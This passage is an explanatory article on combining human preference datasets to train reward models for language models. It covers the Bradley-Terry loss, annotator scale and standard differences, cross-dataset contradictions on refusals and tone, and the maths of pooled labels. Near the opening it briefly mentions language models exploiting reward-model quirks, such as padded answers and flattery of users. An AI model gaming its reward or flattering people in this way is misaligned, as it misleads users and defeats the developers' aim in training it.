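# Combining preference data from annotators who use different scales and standards

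## Reward models, preference labels and what pooling means

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred.

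Good labels are expensive, so developers often pool datasets that different organisations gathered from different people. Pooling means training one reward model on all the labels as if they came from one source. This can cause problems because the annotators usually didn't all answer the same question in the same way.

### From a comparison to a score

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators take part only in the second step. In the third, the reward model replaces them and scores huge numbers of responses that no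 person has read, so the language model can exploit any quirk the reward model has picked up from the labels. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) lists well-known results, including padded answers and flattery of the user.

Annotators compare responses because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Nobody tells the model what that number should be. The only constraint comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices:

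$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and their difference is the reward gap. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

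*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Response A expresses hope that the user's faith will bring strength, while response B is secular and says that healing takes time. Suppose a partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. From the gap of 0.8, the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chooses A and 1.17 if the annotator chooses B. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave to the response that wasn't chosen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A surprising label therefore affects the scores more than an expected one, whether it is informative or a misclick.

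Since only the gap enters the formula, adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that you can even add a different amount for every prompt, so scores of 3 for a poem and 2 for some tax advice don't show which is better. More important for pooling, the formula has no term for the person who chose. It assumes that everyone's choices come from one set of scores and treats all departures from them as chance.

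Another way to train a reward model is to have annotators rate each response separately and fit the model to the ratings by regression. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2. This method uses more of what annotators express, but because the model is fitted to the numbers themselves, each annotator's habits in using the scale also affect the result.

The usual test of a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The result depends on who labelled the held-out pairs. For example, GPT-4 chose some of the labels in RewardBench, a standard benchmark of 2,985 pairs, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

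Pair accuracy ignores how confident the model was. Probability calibration measures how closely the model's predicted preference probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, annotators choose responses to which it gives a 0.7 probability of being preferred about 70% of the time. "Calibration" is also used in this field for scale calibration, which means converting different annotators' ratings to common units. A reward model can have excellent probability calibration on labels from annotators whose ratings were never converted to a common scale.

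### Four reasons why two labels differ

Go back to the grieving user, and suppose one annotator's record favours A and another's favours B.

Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake. She prefers A but clicks B, and would probably click A if she saw the pair again. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) imitated this random error by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs. In general, accuracy held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were swapped. But with 30% swapped, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on one dataset kept only 79% of its peak accuracy, which is poor given that guessing gets half the pairs right. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 at much lower noise levels than those at which accuracy fell. This could improve probability calibration. On another dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.183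 to 0.086 at 30% noise, presumably because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident. Random errors like these don't systematically favour either response, so with enough labels they mostly cancel out.

Annotators who prefer the same response can appear to disagree because they use the rating scale differently. Suppose two annotators rate responses A and B out of 100, and both prefer A. The first gives A 90 and B 70. The second, who marks more harshly, gives A 55 and B 45. They differ in their usual level (the offset) and in how far apart they spread their marks (the slope). Pooling the raw numbers places the first annotator's B, at 70, above the second annotator's A, at 55. Comparing each annotator's own two ratings removes the offset and recovers the shared preference for A. The difference in slope remains, so the first annotator's preference looks stronger, with a gap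 of 20 points against 10.

Something similar appears in HelpSteer3, where annotators marked preferences from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave firm judgments, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but they also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older source, ShareGPT, were easier and the responses closer in quality. The coding prompts slightly support the training explanation, because they also came from ShareGPT and Scale AI's annotators were as firm on them as on everything else.

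The same annotator can choose differently under different instructions. Told to choose the more comforting response, he picks A. Told to mark down anything that assumes facts about the user, he picks B, because A assumes a faith that the prompt never mentioned. Neither choice is a mistake, because the labelling standard changed. A labelling standard is what counts as the better response in a dataset, as set by its instructions, its rubric and the annotators' own habits. Standards can differ even within one published dataset. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told the code annotators to check that the code had enough comments, and told the multilingual annotators to penalise replies in the wrong language.

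Finally, the two annotators may have followed the same instruction with equal care and still want different things, for example because one is religious and the other isn't. Each would repeat their own answer next week, and a better rubric could make them agree only by overruling one of them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared people who had asked a chatbot nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?" (asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants), and found that their preferences still differed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using responses written to express opposing values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country but little between countries. Sorting annotators by nationality would miss most of that variation. The study probably overstates the variation somewhat,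 because its main analysis excludes every case where a participant preferred an ordinary response from the Llama model, which Americans did 61% of the time.

Each cause needs a different response. More labels will deal with slips, and arithmetic can deal with differences in scale. When standards differ, the developer has to pick one or keep them apart, and when values differ, somebody has to decide whose preferences the model will represent. Unfortunately, the label looks the same in every case. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair. Agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three closest judgments for each pair and threw out pairs where even those were far apart. That procedure removes a careful minority as well as careless annotators, and the agreement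 figure rises just as much either way.

### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence on pooling comes from a few public datasets. Each has a different annotator population, meaning a group of labellers recruited in the same way.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the oldest of these datasets in wide use. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes crowdworkers who chose the more helpful and honest of two responses or, when they were deliberately provoking the model, the more harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, confirms that Anthropic collected the two kinds of label separately. Chatbot Arena, an open platform for ranking models, takes votes from the public. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a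 prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and presses one of four buttons. In *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)* (2025), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta derived the dataset's labels from votes on Reddit rather than from annotators in the ordinary sense. The Stanford dataset card lists 385,000 labels in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has ordinary crowdworkers and subject experts label the same comparisons.

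| Dataset | Who labelled | Instruction | Format | Annotator identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful and honest response; in provocation tasks, the more harmful | One of two | Not released |
| Arena | Any visitor to the website | Judge two answers to one's own prompt | A, B, tie, or both bad | Anonymous codes in some releases only |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries | No guidance on what makes a response good | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1–100 | Kept as codes, with personal profiles |
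| Community Alignment | 3,603 hired annotators in five countries | Own opinion only, ignoring what the company might value | Best of four | Kept |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US annotators | Detailed guidelines for five attributes, such as correctness | 0–4 for each attribute | Label merges several people |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 annotators, with specialists for code, science and languages | Detailed guidelines that vary by subject | Seven-step scale from −3 to 3 | Label merges several people |
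| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | Judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then overall | Five-step comparison | Kept as codes |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | None | Comment with the better vote record wins | None; only vote totals |

The format column matters because converting ratings to preferences can lose information. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of responses, and HelpSteer2-Preference contains comparisons of the same responses. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Turning the ratings into preference pairs loses all of those preferences. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider for PRISM partly because ratings can be converted to rankings but not the reverse, though they acknowledge that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's.

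Researchers need the code in the last column, which links all of one person's labels, to estimate that person's scale or to tell a consistent preference from a mistake. Even with the code, there may be few labels per person. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons and the median Community Alignment annotator made 67. Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt.

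### The target standard, and why developers pool anyway

The target standard is the set of preferences that a developer wants the reward model to represent. A company building a tutor for children and one building a coding assistant have different targets, and neither company can fully specify its target in writing. Usually the developer knows the target only through a small trusted dataset of pairs, labelled under the developer's instructions by people whose judgment it has reason to accept. Pooling helps only if it improves the model's predictions of the target preferences. A model trained on six pooled datasets might predict the average annotator very well and still be worse at predicting the people whose preferences matter for the product.

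Collecting enough trusted labels to do without the rest is expensive and slow. According to Lambert, even a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches. Wang and colleagues and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations for HelpSteer2. Labels also become less useful over time, because they work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, and that model keeps changing. Ideally, as Shen and colleagues put it, each application would have its own carefully labelled dataset, but in practice people reuse a few public ones.

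Besides money, a reason to pool datasets is that one annotator population rarely covers everything a model has to do. The HelpSteer2 team removed non-English prompts and filtered out code because its annotators weren't qualified to judge them. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets separately and found that different datasets gave the best results for chat, reasoning and safety, whatever the sample size. This makes it attractive to combine datasets, and some published ones, such as Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, are themselves selections from earlier datasets.

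Volume alone is a weaker reason to pool datasets. In the same experiments, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, and 73.9% when trained on the far larger HH-RLHF. Neither experiment mixed the datasets, so neither shows how adding the larger dataset to the better one would have changed the results.

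## How preference datasets differ and where they contradict each other

Combining two preference datasets is most likely to do harm where their annotators favoured opposite things. The published annotation instructions give only a rough idea of where that happens, so researchers have tried to infer the annotators' preferences from the labels.

### Finding preferences in the labels

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) and the preference data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. The analysis excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so its results mostly concern tone, style and judgment.

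Their method has three steps. The first is to find how paired responses tend to differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from a limited set of features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four for any one pair. Because it has so few, each feature has to capture something that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't.

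At this point a feature is only a number, so in the second step a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and briefly describes how the responses differ. Another model then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if those decisions correlate with the feature's values.

The labels come in at the third step, when the researchers fit a logistic regression for each feature:

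$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is positive when the feature is stronger in A and negative when it is stronger in B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether annotators tended to choose the response with the feature, after controlling for length. Without the length term, any feature common in long answers would look popular.

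Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is response A's chance of winning when A has the feature minus A's chance when response B has it. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, a change of −30 percentage points means that the response with the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other wins about 65%. It does not mean that the win rate falls from 50% to 20%.

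The first two steps don't use the labels, so the researchers can separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, if both responses to every prompt are secular, the annotators' choices can't show whether any of them wanted a religious one.

Movva and colleagues' features predicted the labels less well than a reward model trained on the same data, averaging 0.672 against 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shortfall was worst for HH-RLHF, where the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for Arena. The findings about HH-RLHF therefore describe a small part of what its annotators were responding to. They are also correlations, and a feature can predict choices without having caused them.

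### One instruction, two kinds of response

Movva and colleagues found that PRISM and Community Alignment measure quite different preferences, even though annotators for both datasets came from many backgrounds and received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The datasets may therefore be harder to combine than their similar designs suggest.

In PRISM, the responses to a question about abortion or religion differ mainly in tone and in whether the model gives a real answer. In Community Alignment, the model nearly always answers, in a fairly uniform style, and the responses differ in what they recommend. For example, one might suggest a luxury hotel and another a cheap one. This is probably because PRISM sampled from 21 language models independently, whereas Community Alignment asked one model to write four responses representing "diverse values". PRISM's responses also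 become less varied as a conversation goes on because, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out, the model that wins the first turn supplies all the candidates in later turns.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the sampling method affects which values appear in responses to everyday prompts. With ordinary sampling, 15% of sets of four responses included at least one that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model for diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The share of sets with a response that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression rose from 30% to 53%. When they tried to steer models towards each of these values, standard training methods worked poorly on PRISM's original responses but much better on responses that the researchers had generated to differ.

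If a developer pools the two datasets, Community Alignment will largely determine what the reward model learns about luxury and budget travel, and PRISM will largely determine what it learns about evasive answers. This isn't a conflict, and it may be a good reason to pool them. But PRISM's annotators haven't endorsed Community Alignment's preferences on travel, because they were never asked.

The way responses are generated can create an apparent preference that the annotators probably don't hold. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset, even though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people rejected these responses because the request for diverse values had put sustainability into answers to unrelated questions.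 One user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing response told them to rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about renewable-powered hosting. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down sustainability in answers where it matters.

### Opposite preferences

The datasets contradict each other most clearly on requests that a cautious model would refuse. On Arena, refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. The other two datasets with a similar feature also contradict each other.

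| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

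The rows aren't strictly comparable, since each dataset has its own autoencoder and its own prompts. Still, when Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the feature was strongest, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests and voters almost always choosing the other response. (Reversing the labels on such pairs made a reward model trained on Arena much safer.)

This difference might come from the labelling standards rather than from a disagreement about how a model should behave. An Arena voter who asks for explicit fiction is judging whether a story or a refusal was better, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers who provoked the model were looking for the more harmful response. The same person could easily have produced both labels. If the standards do explain the difference, recruiting a more representative group of annotators wouldn't remove it.

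Movva and colleagues compared five datasets directly by choosing 12 features that made sense in all of them and having one language model check 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Preferences in Reddit and Arena often opposed those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A flippant joke helps a response on Reddit and Arena but hurts it in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone helps a lot on Arena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of all the features tested. Reddit users favor critical answers that stress what could go wrong, while Community Alignment's annotators mark them down.

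Some of these differences are hard to describe as simple reversals. PRISM's annotators disliked responses that asserted definite opinions (−8 points), but they disliked refusals to express an opinion on a controversial topic even more (−14). They seem to have wanted a model that engages with the question and stays balanced. A reward model that learned only to favor more opinionated or less opinionated responses would miss this preference.

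Across the datasets, annotators favoured direct, on-topic answers and generally preferred structured formatting to plain prose. In Community Alignment, a response loses 48 points when it is written in paragraphs instead of lists, although a minority of the annotators there prefer paragraphs.

### How common the contradictions are

A second comparison, in *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), starts from a fixed list of 40 traits, such as politeness or confidence, instead of discovering them. An AI model read pairs of responses from MultiPref, Arena and PRISM and marked which response showed more of each trait, or marked the trait as irrelevant to the pair. Findeis and colleagues then measured how often the human annotators had chosen the response with more of the trait, on a scale from −1 (never) through 0 (half the time) to 1 (always). This is the same scale as the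 change in win rate above, except that Findeis and colleagues don't adjust for length.

The table gives this score for some of the traits, with the share of pairs to which the trait applied in brackets.

| The response... | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.35 (96%) | 0.16 (96%) | 0.27 (94%) |
| makes more confident statements | 0.29 (22%) | 0.23 (43%) | 0.22 (44%) |
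| is more factually correct | 0.51 (14%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.51 (26%) |
| uses more casual language | 0.20 (7%) | 0.20 (12%) | −0.30 (17%) |
| uses more humour | 0.46 (2%) | 0.38 (5%) | −0.16 (1%) |
| refuses to answer | 0.18 (5%) | −0.75 (7%) | −0.33 (16%) |
| contains less harmful information | 0.33 (6%) | −0.33 (6%) | 0.37 (12%) |
| is more offensive | −0.70 (1%) | 0.74 (1%) | −0.43 (2%) |

The datasets agree on the traits that come up most often. People chose longer, more confident and more accurate responses in all three. The sign changes lower down, among traits that apply to few pairs. The reversal on offensiveness is enormous, but on Arena it rests on 70 pairs out of 10,000. For this reason Findeis and colleagues usually multiply the score by the share of pairs, which they call the trait's strength:

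$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here, $\kappa$ is the score in the table, and relevance is the share in brackets. By this measure, offensiveness on Arena comes to less than 0.01, and verbosity comes to 0.16.

Strength could mislead a developer who is deciding whether to pool, though it is a sensible way to summarise a dataset. A reward model learns how to score refusals mainly from pairs in which one response refuses. If those pairs are 7% of Arena and voters picked the refusal in only one in eight of them, the other 93% does little to correct what the model learns from them. When a contradiction is rare, pooling probably won't change the average score much, but the model may still behave badly on the prompts concerned.

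As the refusal row shows, PRISM's annotators disliked refusals too, though less strongly than Arena's. But they preferred less harmful responses, whereas on Arena the preferences about both refusals and harm favored compliance. So a developer can't assume that two datasets that agree about refusals will also agree about harm.

Arena's score of −0.75 for refusals is much more negative than the −31 points that Movva and colleagues found. Their refusal feature covers 16% of pairs, more than twice as many as Arena's, so it presumably includes milder cases. They also removed maths and coding questions and used a different selection of Arena data. The effect is clearly negative, but its size depends on what counts as a refusal.

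The traits depend on an AI model's judgment. Findeis and colleagues checked that judgment against labels from two members of their team on 101 pairs. When both the model and the humans thought a trait applied, they agreed on which response was more verbose 95% of the time, but on which was more factually correct only 64% of the time. The agreement between datasets about accuracy may therefore partly reflect what looks accurate to the model.

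### The same pairs with different annotators

In both comparisons, the prompts, responses and annotators all differ between datasets, so neither can show whether Arena's voters would have chosen differently from PRISM's annotators on the same pair. MultiPref allows a cleaner test because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs. Experts were people with graduate degrees in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

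Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used these labels to ask how much the choice of annotators matters. Each group had only two members, so it had no majority when they disagreed, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Depending on how Jha resolved such disagreements, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, Jha compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts and found similar figures of 30.5% and 8.5%.

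Jha doesn't compare these numbers with what chance alone would produce, so they may overstate the effect of expertise. Suppose that experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable, and that on every pair each person has a 65% chance of choosing the stronger response, a 15% chance of choosing the weaker one and a 20% chance of calling a tie. Two people would then disagree 51.5% of the time. On pairs where both groups were unanimous, their labels would differ 23% of the time and name opposite winners 8% of the time. These rates are very close to what Jha observed. Jha's headline figures therefore can't establish that the groups differ, though the calculation doesn't show that they are the same, because real pairs vary in difficulty. A better test would be whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with each other.

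Findeis and colleagues come close to running that test. They split MultiPref's labels into two sets from experts and two from crowdworkers, and measured the strength of each trait in all four. The two sets from the same kind of annotator never differed by more than 0.02. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in the experts' sets and 0.37 in both of the crowdworkers'. The difference therefore seems real, with crowdworkers favoring length more than experts did, but it is small, and none of the traits with the largest differences changed sign. Jha found another hint of a real difference, which is that three AI judges all agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha couldn't identify why.

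Experts may also use different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes specialists whose safety judgments conflicted because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their labels would produce a standard that none of them uses.

Jha also ranked the six models in MultiPref by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's, and got the same ranking both times. A win rate averages over thousands of comparisons, so most disagreements about individual comparisons cancel out. Changing the annotators moved each model's rate by only about 2 points (the standard deviation was 1.9). Two neighbouring models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. Most of the gaps were between 2.5 and 11.1 points, which is usually enough to prevent a swap. One pair was only 0.8 points apart and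 had a 38% chance of swapping, but it stayed in the same order.

The ranking was stable mostly because it included so few models. With more models in the same range, the gaps between them shrink, but the shifts caused by changing the annotators don't get smaller. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six models, 86% with ten, and almost always with twenty.

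Jha argues that label disagreements affect a reward model more than a leaderboard because the reward model trains on individual labels, but tests this only for AI judges. The argument is only partly right, because random disagreements largely cancel out in training too. Consistent differences, such as the crowdworkers' stronger preference for longer responses, do not cancel out, and a reward model can learn them from labels that don't change a six-model leaderboard.

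### The same responses with a different question

Datasets also differ in the question annotators answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of this difference, collected two kinds of label for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One kind rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and the other compared two responses directly, with "equal" as an option. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, then checked whether the two methods agreed.

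Ratings and direct comparisons agreed on only about 41% of 500 pairs of responses judged by humans. On 45%, one method gave a winner and the other a tie, and on 14% they gave opposite winners. Ratings produced more ties (41% against 31%), which fits the finding from HelpSteer2 that people often prefer one of two responses they rate equally.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the question had stayed the same, because annotators disagree with each other anyway. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choice with the majority choice of three others, counting half an agreement when one was a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63%. So in the human data, changing the question added no obvious disagreement beyond what you would expect from changing the annotator.

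The AI labels are stronger evidence that the format matters, because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the comparisons. The two matched on 42% of about 42,000 pairs and favoured opposite responses on 9%, although some of that may just be the model's inconsistency from one answer to the next. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) suggests a mechanism. When an AI judge sees two responses side by side, small differences in tone or style stand out and can sway the verdict, even if they would hardly affect a separate rating. The human annotators' explanations also suggest that the format changes what people attend to. In one case, those comparing the responses found one dull and preferred the denser alternative, while those rating them separately penalised the dense one for ignoring the instructions.

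In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality used the same five-point scale very differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Their rankings were more similar when they made comparisons, but personal habits remained. Some annotators never called a tie, while others did so in up to a quarter of cases.

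The format used for evaluation also affects which reward model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Human judges then compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. But when the judges rated each response separately, the model trained on ratings gained 5 points and the one trained on comparisons gained 4.3, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage. If a developer's trusted dataset consists of comparisons, other comparison datasets may therefore look like better additions than rating datasets partly because they share its format.

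## What one reward model learns from inconsistent labels

A reward model gives each pair of responses a single reward gap, however much its annotators disagreed. To see which gap it learns, start with one pair that many people have labelled. Let $q$ be the share of all the labels that favour A, and let $\Delta$ be the reward gap $r_A - r_B$. The average loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

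Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of labels for A. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of that share:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If 75% of the labels favour A, the reward gap is log 3, or 1.10. The formula uses only the pooled share, so it makes no difference who supplied the labels.

### Two groups in one dataset

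Suppose two groups label the same pair of responses in equal numbers. Careful annotators choose the better response 90% of the time, and hurried ones choose it 60% of the time. A reward model trained only on the careful group's labels would learn a reward gap of 2.20 between the responses, and one trained only on the hurried group's would learn 0.41. Together, the two groups choose the better response 75% of the time, so a model trained on all the labels learns a gap of 1.10, which is less than the 1.30 average of the two separate gaps.

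The shortfall arises because pooling averages the shares, and a few percentage points change the gap much more near 100% than near 50%. If the careful group went from 90% to 99%, its own gap would grow by 2.40. If the hurried group went from 60% to 69%, its gap would grow by only 0.39. Either change would move the pooled gap from 1.10 to 1.36. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem that the standard method gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

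The better response still scores higher in this example, but the sizes of the gaps can end up in the wrong order. On a second pair, where both groups choose the better response 77% of the time, the model learns a gap of 1.21. This is larger than the gap it learns for the first pair, even though the average of the two groups' gaps is higher for the first pair, at 1.30. That average isn't necessarily right either. If the hurried annotators see the same difference as the careful ones and just make more mistakes, the careful group's 2.20 is the better estimate.

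Now suppose the groups label different topics. The careful annotators get all the cooking questions and the hurried ones get all the legal questions. The reward model can recognise the topic from the prompt, so it can fit each group separately. It learns a gap of 2.20 for cooking and 0.41 for law, even if the difference in quality between responses is the same for both topics. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) saw reward models separate datasets in this way on HH-RLHF. Its provocation prompts look so different from ordinary requests that the models learned which labelling standard applied to each.

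The difference in gaps carries over to the language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for what ideal training against a reward model produces:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is how often the model wrote response $y$ before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the model originally wrote the better and the worse response equally often. After training with $\beta = 1$, it will write the better one 90% of the time for cooking and 60% of the time for law, matching the annotators' error rates. Increasing $\beta$ to 5 raises the legal figure to 88%, but also magnifies any small mistakes in the scores. Such mistakes affect legal answers more anyway. If the reward model has learned to add 0.6 to the score of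 long answers, a long, worse answer will outscore a short, better one on law but not on cooking.

In both of these examples, the groups agree about which response is better. When they disagree, pooling can reverse a group's preference. Suppose 60% of the labels come from a group that chooses A with probability 0.6, and 40% come from a group that chooses A with probability 0.1. The pooled share for A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. The gap is −0.41, so B scores higher, although the group that supplied most of the labels prefers A. B would score higher even if the second group supplied only slightly more than 20% of the labels. A developer who wanted to match the first group's standard would get the wrong answer here even if nobody had made a mistake.

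Whether B's win is unfair to the majority depends on what the 0.6 means. If 60% of the first group firmly prefer A and the other 40% firmly prefer B, then only 40% of all annotators prefer A (36% from the first group and 4% from the second), and B has won fairly. But if everyone in the first group slightly prefers A and picks it only 60% of the time because the choice is hard, then most annotators prefer A, and B wins because the minority's preference is clearer.

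Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous labels show nothing about a disagreement except the pooled share of labels favoring each response. An even split between responses A and B, for example, could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that half the annotators will always prefer A and half B, or that nobody has a preference and the form didn't allow a tie.

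Asking the same person twice separates random choices from lasting ones. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two annotators disagree with each other, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator gives two different answers to the same question, and $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement (the variance between annotators in their average answer, counting A as 1 and B as −1). In the example above, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 48% of the time. If everyone's preference is firm, the same annotator never changes their answer. If individuals choose with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, they change it 36% of the time. The formula assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, so annotators who remember what they said will look more consistent than they are. Repeats also can't reveal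 forced ties. For that, annotators need the option of declining to choose.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Preference labels can't reveal some facts about rewards, even if every annotator is identical and the labels are unlimited. One is the constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. As explained earlier, this constant has no effect on the loss, and it doesn't affect the formula above because it shifts all those rewards equally. It does matter when a developer filters data by comparing responses across prompts, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a large collection of prompts.

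In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect on this kind of filtering. They used HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, which has several responses per prompt, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They trained three versions of a small model on 5,239 prompts. All three learned how the ratings differed within each prompt. One also learned each prompt's average rating, another learned the same averages shuffled between prompts, and the last learned no averages.

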